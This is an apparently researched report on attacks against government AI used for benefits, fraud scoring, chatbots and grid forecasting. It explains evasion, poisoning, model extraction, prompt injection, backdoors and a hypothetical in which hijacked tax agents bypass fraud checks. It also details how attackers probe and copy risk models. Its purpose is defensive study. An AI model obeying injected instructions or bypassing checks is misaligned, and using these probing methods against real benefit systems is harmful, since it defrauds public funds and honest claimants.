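# Securing government AI for benefits, fraud detection and public services as critical infrastructure

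## What government AI systems decide and how they can be attacked

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify benefit and tax claims that are likely to be false, answer questions from the public, process applications and help run physical networks such as the electricity grid. Securing these systems means protecting public money, personal records and the services themselves from people who would mislead, corrupt or overload the software. Some of these services may count as critical infrastructure, meaning systems and services whose loss would seriously harm a country's security, economy or public health and safety. Electricity clearly fits this definition. The legal case for including benefits is harder to make, although an interruption in payments could leave a household without its only income.

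### Four uses

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) lends money to new claimants of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, to support them until their first payment. It made 1.4 million of these advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, according to its December 2025 transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Since about 2022, a machine-learning model has given each request a risk score for how likely it is to be false, according to the barristers' magazine *Counsel*. DWP trained the model on the outcomes of past requests. A request that scores above a set threshold is flagged and goes to a member of staff for checking. In July 2025 this was the only machine-learning model DWP ran at scale, according to the department's fairness assessment, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025).

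Chatbots have less direct power. GOV.UK Chat became available to users of the British government's app in March 2026, without publicity, and officially launched that May. Early demand was strongest for questions about tax, driving and transport, and benefits, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The agency's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the system works. A filter blocks inappropriate questions, and a router sorts the rest by what the user seems to want. A search then finds the passages of official guidance closest in meaning to the question. A large language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text to produce new text, writes an answer from those passages, and a second filter checks it. The model comes from the American company Anthropic and runs on Amazon's cloud. The agency's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK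 Chat* (2026) reports that the latest accuracy score is 90% and that inaccurate answers were often just incomplete. Even so, an incomplete answer about eligibility can cause someone to miss out on a benefit.

An agent goes further than a chatbot by carrying out steps of a task. Worcestershire County Council uses one to check the photographs, dates of birth and proofs of address in applications for concessionary bus passes. In its first eight months, the agent processed almost 2,500 applications and nearly 7,500 documents, with human oversight before each final decision (Lepone, 2026, *AI helps Worcestershire CC process 2,500 bus pass applications*). Ukraine lets its national agent, Diia.AI, do more. Built around Google's Gemini model, it generates a residency certificate within minutes of a citizen's typed request (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2026, *Diia.AI on mobile*).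 Citizens had obtained over 6,000 certificates through the web version by March 2026 (RBC-Ukraine, *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*). The ministry later said that 3 million people used the mobile agent in its first month (EconoTimes, *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month*). A wrongly issued certificate can do more harm than a wrongly issued bus pass because it can serve as evidence for another claim at a different office.

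The fourth use, forecasting solar generation, is further from the claimant. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) must keep electricity supply and demand in balance, and it pays for reserve capacity in case its forecasts are wrong. Its control room now uses an AI solar forecast to help decide how much reserve to buy, according to pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025). Open Climate Fix, the non-profit that developed the tool, says it saves £30 million a year and has halved large errors, in *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m*. An attacker who pushed the forecast too high would leave NESO short of reserve, and one who pushed it too low would make NESO waste money. The damage could also spread, because NESO uses its forecasts to calculate other things, such as power flows, according to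 the draft of its *Energy Forecasting Strategy*.

AI systems that prioritise inspections are more like those used for benefits. The Valley Environment Service's *Risk model prioritising environmental monitoring*, an entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, describes ranking companies by compliance record, environmental relevance and time since the last inspection. A polluter would want to rank near the bottom for much the same reason that a fraudster wants a low risk score.

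### The path of one claim

Suppose a woman who has just lost her job claims Universal Credit and asks for an advance. Like every applicant, she supplies the facts herself, so more people can attack the form than any other part of the system. An applicant can invent a tenancy, leave out a partner or apply in a stolen name. An insider, or someone at the firm that supplies the software, could alter the form after it arrives.

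The next step is data matching, which compares her record with records held elsewhere, such as immigration or bank data, to find discrepancies. (DWP runs this separately from the advances model, and other schemes combine the two.) Anyone who can change the other records can make a false claim look consistent, or an honest one look false. Ukraine's national cyber incident team has warned that a hacking group known as UAC-0173 targets people who work with state registers so that it can alter official data, as reported in Компьютерное Обозрение's *Хакери атакують фахівців із доступом до державних реєстрів*. Attackers could also go through private data suppliers. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) warns in its *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) for public bodies that one compromised provider of real-time data could disrupt several public services at once.

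The claim data then goes to the model, which returns a risk score in real time. An outsider has no access to the model but chooses much of the data it receives. DWP lets people make another request after it declines one, which protects honest applicants who made a mistake but also gives fraudsters a second attempt. An insider could leak which details raise the score, or tamper with the model. DWP lists no third party behind this model, so there are fewer opportunities to attack it through a supplier than there are for GOV.UK Chat or Diia.AI, which both rely on an outside company's model.

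If the score passes the threshold, the request goes to a DWP employee. An insider who raised the threshold, which is a single setting, could let thousands of requests bypass the employee without altering any of them. The employee also receives some requests from a control sample, which the department picks at random regardless of risk score. The employee does not see the score and is not told whether the model flagged the request.

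The employee reviews the available information and approves or declines the request. At this stage, an outsider can submit forged evidence, an insider can take a bribe, and a large backlog can leave staff too little time to check properly. DWP calls human intervention the "ultimate safeguard", which is fair for requests that reach a human. But requests that score low and trigger no other control are approved automatically, so a fraudster who keeps the score low without triggering another control avoids human review.

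An intruder or a clerk who changes an honest claimant's bank details after the check can steal the payment without making a false claim. DWP retrains the model on past outcomes when its performance drops, so a false claim that nobody discovers may enter the training data as an example of an honest one.

### What an attack can damage

Security specialists classify the damage from an attack by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, links eleven types of attack on AI to these three aims (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025).

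Confidentiality means keeping information secret. A claim file may hold a diagnosis, a bank balance or the new address of someone who has left a violent partner, and confidentiality fails when an unauthorized person reads the file. Integrity means keeping information uncorrupted. It fails if someone edits an earnings record so that an honest claimant appears to have hidden a job and loses her payment.

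Availability means keeping the service running, and it can fail without an attack. The Kansas Department of Labor was running on 1970s technology when the COVID-19 pandemic began. Calls jumped from 15,000 to 1.5 million a day and the system nearly collapsed, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026). AI makes such surges easier to create. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines flooding as a rise in the number or complexity of requests that could strain an unprepared service. The researchers collected 84 potential cases from 11 jurisdictions and think flooding is probably already common, mostly because language models make text so easy to produce. They expect the highest near-term risk in services that are complex and offer money, as many benefits do. Many of the people behind such a surge will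 be honest claimants who can finally manage the form, so a public body can't treat all the extra demand as hostile.

One attack can hit all three aims. NCSC-IE describes a hypothetical tax authority whose AI agents sort cases and trigger refunds. In the scenario, a criminal breaks into the platform that coordinates the agents, gets them to bypass the fraud checks and issues false refunds in bulk. The agents also misclassify honest filings, taxpayer data leaks, and the investigation disrupts normal work. Each step uses a permission that an agent would need for its ordinary job.

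### Five ways to attack a model

Evasion means shaping an input so that a model misclassifies it, without changing the model. For example, a fraudster who suspects that new bank accounts raise the risk score uses an old one.

Data poisoning means planting false or malicious material in the data that a model learns from or looks up. In an early example from 2016, Twitter users fed abusive messages to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and within 24 hours it was producing abusive messages too.

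Model extraction means building a working copy of a model by observing its answers to many inputs. An attacker can use the copy to test claims in private, which would undermine some of the secrecy DWP seeks by withholding the architecture and training data of its advances model.

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its operator's. According to NCSC-IE, this works because these models cannot reliably tell legitimate instructions from malicious content in the data they process.

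A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A scoring model might perform well in every test and still give a low score to any claim that names a particular employer. Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or altering the model directly.

Exposure to these attacks varies considerably with a system's design. In the GOV.UK Chat pilots, which covered about 26,000 questions, the team counted 508 jailbreaking attempts, in which users tried to trick the system into giving an inappropriate or harmful answer. The Government Digital Service reports that its safeguards stopped all of them. This is encouraging evidence about hostile users but much weaker evidence about hostile documents. GOV.UK Chat draws only on guidance the government has published, so an attacker would first have to get text onto an official page. An agent that checks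 bus pass applications lacks this protection because strangers upload the documents. If a language model reads those documents, any of them could contain a prompt injection.

### Counting the errors

A hypothetical benefits scheme receives one million claims, of which 10,000 (1%) are false. Its model flags 80% of the false claims (8,000) and 5% of the honest ones (49,500), so about one in seven of the 57,500 flagged claims is false. The model misses the other 2,000 false claims, and the scheme catches the 8,000 it flags only if the human checkers recognise them as false.

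Most of the people flagged are honest because honest people far outnumber the rest. Even so, the example scheme is generous to the technology. Checking its flagged claims finds false ones about 14 times as often as checking at random, while DWP puts the figure for its own model at around three times.

Moving the threshold cannot remove both kinds of error, because the scores of honest and false claims overlap. Some honest people resemble cheats on paper because they have just moved house, opened a new account and started irregular work, and some cheats look ordinary. The table assumes that the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width. The stricter threshold flags 1% of honest claims and the looser one flags 10%.

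| Threshold | False claims caught | False claims missed | Honest claims flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter (higher score needed) | 5,640 | 4,360 | 9,900 | 36% |
| Example scheme | 8,000 | 2,000 | 49,500 | 14% |
| Looser (lower score needed) | 8,860 | 1,140 | 99,000 | 8% |

Moving from the middle row to the bottom row catches 860 more false claims but also flags 49,500 more honest ones, or about 58 for each extra false claim caught. Whether that is worth it depends on how much a false claim costs and how a flag affects an honest claimant. DWP reports a median delay of one extra day for flagged advances that it later approves. The trade-off would be very different in a scheme that suspended payment for months. Staff time also matters. If flooding doubled the number of claims and nothing else changed, staff in the example scheme would have 115,000 checks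 to make.

Only a model that better separates false claims from honest ones can reduce both missed fraud and false alarms at once. Successful evasion makes the two harder to separate by lowering the scores of false claims into the range of honest ones. The agency must then either accept more losses or lower the threshold and flag more honest people.

### Who attacks, and what they want

Opportunists want a modest sum for themselves. They hide a partner or understate their savings, usually on one claim in their own name, and they have little reason to study the model. In the example scheme, many of the 2,000 missed claims could belong to opportunists who were simply lucky.

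Organised fraud groups want repeatable income. The average Universal Credit advance is only about £570, so a group needs to claim many of them, typically under stolen or invented identities. A group that learns which details keep the risk score low can use that knowledge on every later claim, so model extraction makes more sense for a group than for a lone fraudster.

Hostile states may attack for reasons other than money. NCSC-IE describes them as having funds, skilled people and strategic aims, and its scenarios include them corrupting a medical diagnosis tool to undermine public trust and leak patient records. Attacking a benefits system could similarly give them access to files on millions of residents and the power to stop payments at a damaging time.

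Insiders already have access, and their motives vary the most. Some want money, either from their own fraud or from bribes. Others have a grievance. In another NCSC-IE scenario, a disgruntled employee at an electricity grid operator alters historical consumption data until the AI forecasts go wrong, causing shortages in some areas and overloads in others. Some insiders mean no harm. NCSC-IE also counts unauthorised use of AI tools as an insider threat, which could include a caseworker pasting a claimant's file into a public chatbot to save time.

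## Theory: why a system that pays claims can be probed and gamed

A fraud model learns from past claims. Once an agency starts using the model, people have a reason to make their claims look different, and the patterns it learned begin to fail. Computer scientists have studied this as a two-player game since 2004, starting with spam filters. Spam filters are a reasonable comparison for benefits checks because spam senders, like claimants, choose most of what the system reads and can always try again.

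### A game between the agency and the claimant

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models classification as a game between a classifier and an adversary, such as a spammer. The spammer gains if a spam message gets through but loses something with every feature it changes. It therefore looks for the set of changes that would fool the classifier with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain. The classifier can counter this by calculating which spam messages a rational spammer would have disguised as each incoming message, and counting their probability towards blocking it.

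The researchers tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 innocent words to each message, the filter missed all 481. A filter prepared for this trick missed only 93. The setup favored the defender, however, because each side knew what the other stood to gain or lose and the filter was designed for the trick being used. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, even the prepared filter missed 164. Repeated rounds did not lead to a stable outcome. Words that the spammer had used became suspicious, dropped out of use and then became useful again. A benefits agency that keeps retraining its system on recent fraud could likewise become vulnerable to older tricks again.

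Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, applied the idea to people who are not necessarily criminals. Their opening example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books at home, because books predict success. Parents who learn this can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. In the game, the agency commits to a rule *f*, and the claimant then responds. A claimant with true features *x* presents *x′*, which she picks to maximise

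*b* · *f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *f*(*x′*) is 1 if the rule approves the claim and 0 otherwise, *b* is the value of approval, and *c* is the cost of the change, including forged papers, time and the risk of punishment. Someone who would pass anyway changes nothing. Everyone else finds the version of the claim that passes with the lowest *c* and presents it if that *c* is less than *b*.

Suppose a rule approves anyone with a tenancy agreement, and a forged agreement costs £50. Someone who forges one to get the average Universal Credit advance of £570, and never repays it, makes a profit of £520. Once the rule is known, every dishonest applicant will have an agreement, and the document will no longer distinguish them from honest applicants. If a forgery cost £600, nobody would buy one to get this advance. However well a feature predicted fraud in past data, it protects the scheme only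 if faking it costs more than approval is worth. The same feature could therefore protect a £570 advance but not a £20,000 grant.

Agencies can measure how hard different kinds of data are to fake. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, using an app that recorded how they used their phones. The researchers paid participants to change particular habits and learned which ones were easy to fake. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and simple averages were easier to change than irregular patterns. In a benefits system, records that someone else keeps, such as an employer's payroll report, are comparable to incoming calls. They are harder to fake than an entry on a claim form, though someone could still bribe the record-keeper.

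### Trying again

The model in the example scheme flags 80% of false claims, so a false claim has a 20% chance of getting past it. Suppose a fraudster submits *n* versions of a claim with different details, and each version passes or fails independently. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 67% for five attempts and 89% for ten.

Independence does much of the work in that calculation. The table shows what happens without it.

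| Assumption about repeated attempts | One attempt | Five attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version passes or fails independently | 20% | 67% | 89% |
| The same fixed detail decides every attempt | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The agency recognises half of all retries and stops the series | 20% | 33% | 33% |
| Each refusal teaches enough to add five percentage points | 20% | 84% | over 99% |

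A fraudster can't change some details, such as the age of a stolen identity. If that age alone produces the high risk score, changing the rent or the employer won't help. An agency can also link attempts through a shared bank account, phone or device. Even if it recognises only half of the retries, the fraudster's chance of success never rises above one in three.

Using a new identity for each attempt makes the attempts harder to link, but identities cost money. At a 20% pass rate, an attempt at a £570 advance brings in £114 on average, so the fraud loses money once an identity costs more than £114. Halving the pass rate would halve this break-even cost. An agency can therefore make retrying unprofitable without a perfect model, as long as it also makes new identities expensive to obtain and use.

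Learning from refusals works in the fraudster's favour, and a passing pattern stays useful until the agency retrains the model or someone notices.

### What approvals and refusals teach

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes how an attacker can learn a rule, starting with one case that failed and one that passed. The attacker changes the failed case one detail at a time until it matches the other. The change that flips the result identifies a detail that matters. With 20 details, this takes at most 20 claims. If that detail is a number, the attacker can then close in on the cut-off by repeatedly halving the range. For declared savings of between £0 and £1,280, seven more claims are enough to locate the cut-off to within £10.

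The attacker needs only one slightly altered version of a claim that passes, which is much less than a full copy of the model. For linear models, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can find a passing version with nearly the least possible change in a manageable number of queries if the features are continuous. If the features are yes-or-no, even working out which ones matter can be computationally intractable, but the attacker can still find a passing version that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes.

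The theoretical attacker can submit anything, as often as necessary, and gets a clear answer each time. A benefit fraudster has to commit a crime and use up an identity for each query, then wait for the result. Some do it anyway. Linda Miller's *The AI Threat to Fraud Detection* cites fraud investigators who described criminal networks that submit hundreds of scripted applications and move to call centres when the online ones fail.

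Model extraction can also begin with ordinary decisions. If a linear model approves two claims, it must also approve any claim whose details lie on the line between them. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to calculate every result that past decisions already determine. A dishonest adviser who has seen hundreds of clients' results could therefore have a partial copy of the model without submitting a false claim. *Security and Privacy Considerations for Machine Learning Models* (Sehatbakhsh, Daw and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar risk, in which a broker for government-backed loans repeatedly queries the risk model to find its thresholds.

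A system that returns a score reveals far more than one that answers yes or no. Each score gives an equation in the model's unknown weights. A linear score with 20 weights and a constant has 21 unknowns, so the scores for 21 well-chosen inputs are enough to find them all.

Flagged advances take longer to approve, so a group could also guess which of its requests the model had flagged by tracking how long each approval took. The control sample makes these guesses less reliable, because some low-scoring requests also wait for human review.

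### How much one refusal letter gives away

Claimants need to know why a decision was made so they can correct mistakes or challenge it. Björkegren and colleagues note that European data protection law also requires "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems, but that clearer explanations make gaming easier. Miller goes further, arguing that letters explaining why a claim was flagged give criminals "a road map" for reverse-engineering the model.

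A refusal that gives no reason reveals very little. Information theory measures how surprising a message is in bits, where one bit is the information gained from a fair coin toss. A fraudster who expects to fail 80% of the time, as in the example scheme, learns about 0.3 bits from a refusal and about 2.3 bits from an approval, roughly seven times as much. An agency can't hide an approval from the people it pays.

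Giving reasons for a refusal reveals more to an attacker than the refusal alone, and how much more depends on what the reasons contain. A letter that names the one detail out of 20 that caused the refusal provides about 4.3 bits of information if all 20 were equally likely. The attacker no longer has to test the details one by one, which could have taken 20 claims. That is a real loss for the agency, but a fraudster would still need to find the cut-off for that detail.

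A decision letter reveals the most about the model when it gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. Otto and colleagues proved that just one can expose an entire linear model. If the size of the change is measured as straight-line distance, the shortest path from a refused claim to an approved one meets the boundary between refusals and approvals at a right angle. The path's direction gives the relative weight of every feature, and the point where it meets the boundary gives the threshold. If the size is measured another way, such as by adding up the changes to each field, the attacker may need one more explanation than there are features, so 21 for a model with 20.

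More complicated models can also be copied. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) used a small number of queries to build faithful copies of models trained on real-world data. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) extends exact reconstruction to decision trees, which split cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and to forests of such trees.

Miller's warning therefore holds for precise counterfactuals but is much weaker for ordinary letters. The one-letter result holds only if the letter gives the exact nearest counterfactual across every feature, the model is linear, and the attacker knows how distance is measured. A letter stating that the claimant has not shown she lives at the address meets none of these conditions. It mostly repeats a requirement for the benefit that the law already makes public.

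DWP hides the risk score from the employee who checks an advance, so the employee's written reasons cannot reveal the threshold.

An agency can therefore explain much of a decision without exposing the model. It can name the records it relied on, describe the discrepancy ("your employer reported earnings in March"), cite the legal condition and list the evidence that would resolve the matter, while withholding the model's weights, the score and the threshold. The discrepancy is also more useful to the claimant than a risk score of 63, because it gives her something specific to answer. If a decision rests on the score alone, however, the agency can't give her a useful explanation without exposing the model, which is a good reason not to make such decisions.

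*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) shows that releasing some true information about a rule can produce more accurate decisions than publishing all of it, because it can help qualified people pass without helping unqualified people enough for them to pass too. Suppose faking a record costs three-quarters of what approval is worth. A cheat who knows the record is decisive will fake it, but one who thinks there is only an even chance that it matters will not, because the expected gain is half the value of approval. Finding the best amount to reveal is computationally intractable in general, so the result supports the principle of partial disclosure more than any particular disclosure.

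### The case for and against secrecy

In the nineteenth century, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security engineers have applied his principle widely, and it counts against relying on a hidden fraud model. Hardt and colleagues similarly call secrecy "not a robust solution", because information about a classifier may leak, and outsiders can often infer it from the classifier's results.

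The analogy to a cipher key has limits. A key is random and its owner can replace it in seconds, but a fraud model's weights have to track real fraud, so the agency cannot change them at will, and every decision reveals a little about them. Random selection is the closest thing a benefits system has to a key. If an agency sends a random 2% of claims to a human reviewer, a group that files 100 claims has an 87% chance of having at least one reviewed, even if it knows about the random checks and no matter how well it has learned the model.

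Secrecy can also hurt the organization that relies on it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a lender that designs its rule to withstand gaming but keeps the rule hidden. Applicants respond to their guess at the rule, which they base on the results of people they know. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the lender's error rate when applicants respond to this guess, minus its error rate when they respond to the real rule. If the price is positive, the lender would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

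Small mistakes in guessing the rule can have large effects, because applicants adjust their records just enough to qualify. If they misjudge the rule slightly, many fall short together. Suppose a rule would make errors on 5% of applicants if published, and secrecy changes the result for 12%. Secrecy can correct errors for at most 5% of applicants, so at least 7% must go from a correct result to a wrong one. The overall error rate therefore rises by at least two percentage points. In general, secrecy is sure to hurt the lender if it changes results for more than twice the share of applicants that the published rule gets wrong.

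Ghalme and colleagues then tested the idea on 20,222 records from Prosper, an American lending platform, with simulated applicants. Secrecy lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points when applicants had seen only a few earlier decisions, and by about four points even when they had seen 4,096. It did the most harm to creditworthy people with few connections. One simulated applicant would have qualified on her true record, but most of her contacts had been refused. She misjudged the rule, changed her application and was refused the loan.

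*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for rules that change over time. In its model, applicants cannot see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones. In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows with the length of the applicants' memory. If each rule counts for 90% as much as the one that followed it, mistakes can increase by a factor of up to ten.

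None of this shows that publishing an ordinary fraud model is safe. The lender in Ghalme's study has already built a rule that withstands gaming, which most agencies have not done. The researchers also found cases in which secrecy helped. In the Kenyan experiment, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Telling them how the rule worked cut the performance of ordinary models by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for models designed to withstand gaming.

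Björkegren and colleagues also cite a study from Colombia in which local officials learned the formula for deciding eligibility for social programmes. The manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. This evidence mainly concerns disclosure to insiders who can alter many records, which is probably more dangerous than disclosure in a letter to one claimant.

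I think these results support disclosing the conditions of a benefit and the records an agency uses, but keeping the exact weights and threshold confidential for as long as they can be kept secret. They do not support a scheme that would fail if the threshold leaked.

### The cost to honest claimants

An agency can make a rule harder to game by setting a stricter threshold, but honest claimants then have to meet it too. Suppose that, before anyone tries to change their score, honest claims have risk scores below 50 and false claims score 50 or more. Removing each point costs £20, and avoiding a flag is worth £400. If the agency flags scores of 50 or more, anyone whose false claim scores below 70 can profitably avoid a flag. Lowering the threshold to 30 makes this unprofitable for every false claim, because even one that scores 50 would have to lose more than 20 points. But an honest claimant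 who would score 45 now has to spend about £300 on documents, travel and time off work to avoid a flag.

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden as the average cost that qualified people bear to be accepted. They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, any gain in accuracy against gaming increases this burden. Among the reasonable rules, the best one for the institution is therefore the worst for qualified applicants. They recommend weighing accuracy against burden and choosing a rule that compromises between them.

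The burden also falls unevenly. If removing a point costs another honest claimant £30, perhaps because she has no internet access or speaks little English, she would have to spend about £450 to gain £400. She gives up, and the rule treats her like a cheat. Milli and colleagues proved that making a rule stricter widens the gap between groups when one group faces higher costs, and usually also when its qualified members tend to score lower. They found the second condition in a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, where Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs.

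A flag in a benefits system should lead to a check rather than a refusal, so a flagged claimant may face only a short delay, unless the agency stops payment while it investigates.

### What the models assume away

Most of these models assume that claimants are more knowledgeable and skilled than they are. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point out that perfectly informed, rational agents would produce sudden jumps in how a population responds to a rule, and that researchers often do not see such jumps in practice. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) replaces the perfectly rational applicant with a more realistic one. Someone who has just lost her job is unlikely to calculate the easiest way to cross a decision boundary, and may not know that there is a model.

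The theory also mostly leaves out human reviewers, since the classifier's answer is final in the standard game. In the example scheme, reviewers see only the claims that the model flags, so they cannot catch the 20% of false claims that it misses, and their own mistakes let more through. If they recognise nine in ten of the flagged false claims, 28% of false claims succeed, and the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 81%.

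Reviewers can also do things that a fixed rule cannot, such as telephoning a landlord or asking a question that the model has no field for. Two reviewers may decide the same case differently, which makes their behaviour harder to learn by probing. Dalvi and colleagues expected that classifiers facing an adversary would always need regular human intervention.

The standard models also treat each claimant as acting alone. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) allows one person's manipulation to affect another's, but an organised fraud group also pools what it learns. If learning a rule costs £10,000 in wasted identities, a lone cheat who wants a £570 advance would lose money by paying that. A group recovers the money after 18 successful claims and profits from every later one.

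Groups can also plan ahead. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) considers people who return repeatedly and care about future rounds. A group of such people might accept some refusals now to influence how the agency retrains its model. So the standard theory probably overstates the threat from ordinary claimants and understates the threat from organised fraud.

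## Experiments: attacks on scoring models and language models

Real claimants can change only some details of a claim, although in theory they could change any of them with enough effort or money. Much of the recent research on fraud models tries to measure how much this limit protects the defender. In the studies cited here, researchers attacked models they had trained themselves on public or artificial data, mostly about card payments and loans. None attacked a model that a government uses. The results are therefore better evidence of which designs are fragile than of how easily someone could cheat DWP.

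### Why tables differ from images

Much of the early work on evasion used images. An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph slightly and still have a valid photograph. If the changes are small enough, a person won't notice them, but a model may misclassify the picture.

Records in a table have to obey rules. A payment must be more than zero, and a card can't be partly Visa and partly Mastercard. Some fields also depend on others. The monthly instalment on a loan follows from the amount *L*, the monthly interest rate *r* and the number of months *t*:

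instalment = *L* · *r*(1 + *r*)ᵗ / ((1 + *r*)ᵗ − 1)

A $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months costs about $332 a month. An attack that lowers the instalment to $300 and changes nothing else produces an impossible loan, which a simple check can reject before it reaches the model.

These rules give less protection than researchers once thought. In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) derived rules from combinations of values that rarely or never occur together in a dataset. Their attack finds a change that fools the model, then repairs the record until it breaks none of the rules. Earlier work reported success rates of at most 60% for attacks that obeyed one common type of rule, and concluded that the rules made models safer. Ben-Tov and colleagues reached 87.6% with the same type of rule and a better attack. However, their attacker knew the design of the neural network, which an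 outsider normally would not.

Attackers also can't control many of the fields. A borrower states her own income but can't edit her credit bureau file. But tables are easier to attack than images in one respect, because the change doesn't have to be invisible. Investigators look only at the most suspicious payments, so they may never see a strange record with a low risk score.

### Evading a fraud model with valid records

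*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these restrictions matter, using four public datasets of card payments and loans. In the main test, the attacker could see inside a neural network and shift each field by a small amount. The researchers counted the predictions that changed while the record stayed valid. The table gives averages over three runs for two of the datasets.

| How the attack treats the rules | Loans | Online card payments |
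|---|---|---|
| Ignores them; researchers then discard invalid records | 3.7 | 0 |
| Repairs the record at every step | 2,071 | 93.7 |
| Repairs the record and leaves the institution's fields alone | 2,832.3 | 4.3 |

The attack in the first row almost never succeeded against either model, but only because it was bad at producing valid records. A version that followed the instalment formula from the start changed thousands of loan predictions.

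Locking the fields that borrowers don't control did not protect the loan model, which relied heavily on what borrowers say about themselves. The attack changed about 2,830 predictions with or without the lock, and with the lock, every altered record was valid. For online payments, most of the useful signals were in fields that the payer can't change, and locking those fields cut successful attacks by 95%.

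These counts include any changed prediction, so some are good loans that the model began to reject. The loan model was also weak before the attack. The researchers scored each model by PR-AUC, which measures how well it ranks bad cases above good ones and has a maximum of 1. A random ranking of these loans would score about 0.20, because 20% of them went bad. The model scored 0.308 before the attack and 0.105 after it, which is worse than chance.

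The best defence for the neural network was adversarial training, which adds attacked records to the training data. It raised the loan model's score under attack to 0.316 and brought smaller gains on online payments and simulated card payments. But the researchers trained and tested with the same kind of attack, so the model was prepared for a known attack, like the spam filter Dalvi and colleagues tested. A simpler defence, which trims extreme values before they reach the model, did not help on loans and made results worse on the two payment datasets.

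Many fraud teams use models built from decision trees instead of neural networks, and there is less evidence on these. The rule-respecting attack needs information that tree models don't provide, so Zeng and colleagues used one that ignored the rules. It ruined the tree model's ranking of online payments, but only about 3% of the altered records were valid. The researchers did not test how well a tree model would withstand an attacker who keeps every record valid.

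In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested an attack on a simple model using a dataset of 284,807 European card payments. Shifting 28 anonymised numbers by 2.2 each cut the share of fraud the model caught from 92% to 56%. The data's publishers created these numbers by mathematically blending the original fields to protect confidentiality, and a fraudster cannot set a blend directly. Zeng and colleagues allowed much smaller shifts on the same dataset and did not change any of their neural network's predictions. The drop to 56% shows that the model is sensitive to the shifts, but not that anyone could make a payment that exploits this.

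### Learning from repeated refusals

A fraudster usually learns only whether each attempt succeeds. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack built for this situation using reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and error. The software submits a payment, observes whether the fraud system accepts or blocks it, and adjusts the next one. The table shows the share of payments accepted in a test on artificial data. A random forest is a model that combines the votes of many decision trees.

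| Model | Fields the attacker controls | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | All | 15% | 37% | 75% |
| Random forest | Details of the payment only | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Neural network | All | 72% | 86% | 89% |
| Neural network | Details of the payment only | 79% | 93% | 97% |

The random forest held up well when the attacker could not alter the history of the customer or the payment terminal. Its miss rate rose modestly, from 18% for ordinary fraud to 28% after 4,000 attempts. The neural network failed badly under the same conditions. The two models had caught almost the same share of ordinary fraud, 82% for the forest and 81% for the neural network, so an agency that compared them only on past cases would have had no reason to prefer the forest.

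The forest did less well on real card payments. Even when three-quarters of the fields were fixed or unknown to the attacker, it accepted nearly half of the first 300 attempts. Because the data was anonymised, the researchers had to choose those fields at random, so this test doesn't reproduce the limits a real fraudster faces.

An agency might also buy a model pretrained to work on many kinds of table. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found that such models were generally easier to evade than the best conventional ones.

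### Copying a model

In *Cutpurse*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help an attacker copy a model. They trained five common types of model on six public datasets covering subjects from crops to incomes. They measured success by fidelity, the share of new cases on which the copy and the original agree. The attacker could submit up to 1,000 cases (100 for the smallest dataset), knew the type of model and had a few example records. For each case, the system returned its decision and the probability of every possible answer.

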